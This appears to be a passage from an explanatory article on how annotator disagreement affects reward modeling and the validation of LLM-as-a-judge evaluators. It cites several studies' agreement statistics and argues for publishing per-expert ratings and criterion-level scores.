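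A vote share alone does not determine the variance. If the gap between two replies' average scores and the spread of opinion both double, the expected vote stays the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this kind of ambiguity by supplementing soft labels from several annotators with rough quality scores for individual replies.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) covers a different task, finding arguments with an unstated premise. It compares a model trained on majority labels with one trained on soft labels, which keep the annotators' disagreement. The soft-label model found 70.6% of the implicit cases, on which annotators disagreed most, while the majority-label model found 60.8%. The models' training objectives also differed, and the researchers note that their preliminary results do not isolate the effect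 of keeping the disagreement.

### Testing judges on divided pairs

Disagreement also matters when researchers test an automatic judge. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to compare replies from MultiPref, with ties allowed. It named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. A reader couldn't tell from its verdicts alone that people had disagreed on some of the pairs.

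Reporting an automatic judge's results by level of human agreement shows how disagreement affects its score. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labeled each item and were unanimous on about 25%, where the judge scored 0.93 with yes-or-no labels. The judge's performance depended strongly on how much the annotators agreed, so a single average would partly reflect how many easy items the test contained.

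A forced choice can hide the fact that a rater found more than one option reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) distinguishes between asking raters for one option and asking for every option they consider reasonable. Suppose experts find both reports acceptable in half of all pairs, but choose the longer one when they have to pick. A judge that also favors length will match them more often than one that favors brevity, even if both judges always choose a report the experts find acceptable.

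In an experiment on toxic comments with five commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their own method selected. Rating toxicity is simpler than choosing between reports, so the effect may not be the same size for reports. But Lv and colleagues made their experts choose one report from every pair, and used the experts' optional confidence ratings only to decide which pairs to re-examine.

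### Separate scores and separate experts

A two-to-one vote shows that experts were divided, while scores on separate criteria can show that one report had better coverage and the other was easier to read. Readers can then apply their own priorities. For *DRBench Pro*, three experts rated 72 reports from 1 to 10 on breadth, depth and overall quality. The benchmark's automatic scores had Spearman rank correlations of 0.777 to 0.833 with the experts' average ratings on the three scales. Averages hide any differences between the experts, so criterion scores keep disagreement visible only if researchers also publish each expert's ratings.

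The choice of criteria may matter more than their weights. When *DeepResearch Bench* removed all the weights from its judge's criteria, the judge's agreement with the experts barely changed, from 71.33% to 71.11%. Lv and colleagues' judge matched the majority on only 48.78% of pairs, no better than chance, when it used a fixed list of general criteria. Neither test gave each expert a personal set of weights, so experts may still weigh the same criteria differently.

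Publishing results for each expert is the simplest of these methods, since it needs no new labels. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students in machine learning and an automatic judge rated 100 responses on a five-point scale from rejection to endorsement. The judge gave the same rating as one student 80% of the time and as the other 62% of the time, while the students matched each other only 56% of the time. Nearly all the differences were of a single point. The separate figures show that the judge mostly follows one student's use of the scale. The average of 71% would hide this and suggest only that the judge agrees with people better than they agree with each other.

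Measuring how well an automatic judge matches individual experts requires enough judgments from each. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators each labeled 30 responses as violating a given rule or not. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time overall, close to the 88.9% rate at which they agreed with each other. But for one annotator with 26 matches out of 30, the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 95%, which is too wide to show whether the judge agrees with that person more or less often than with the others.
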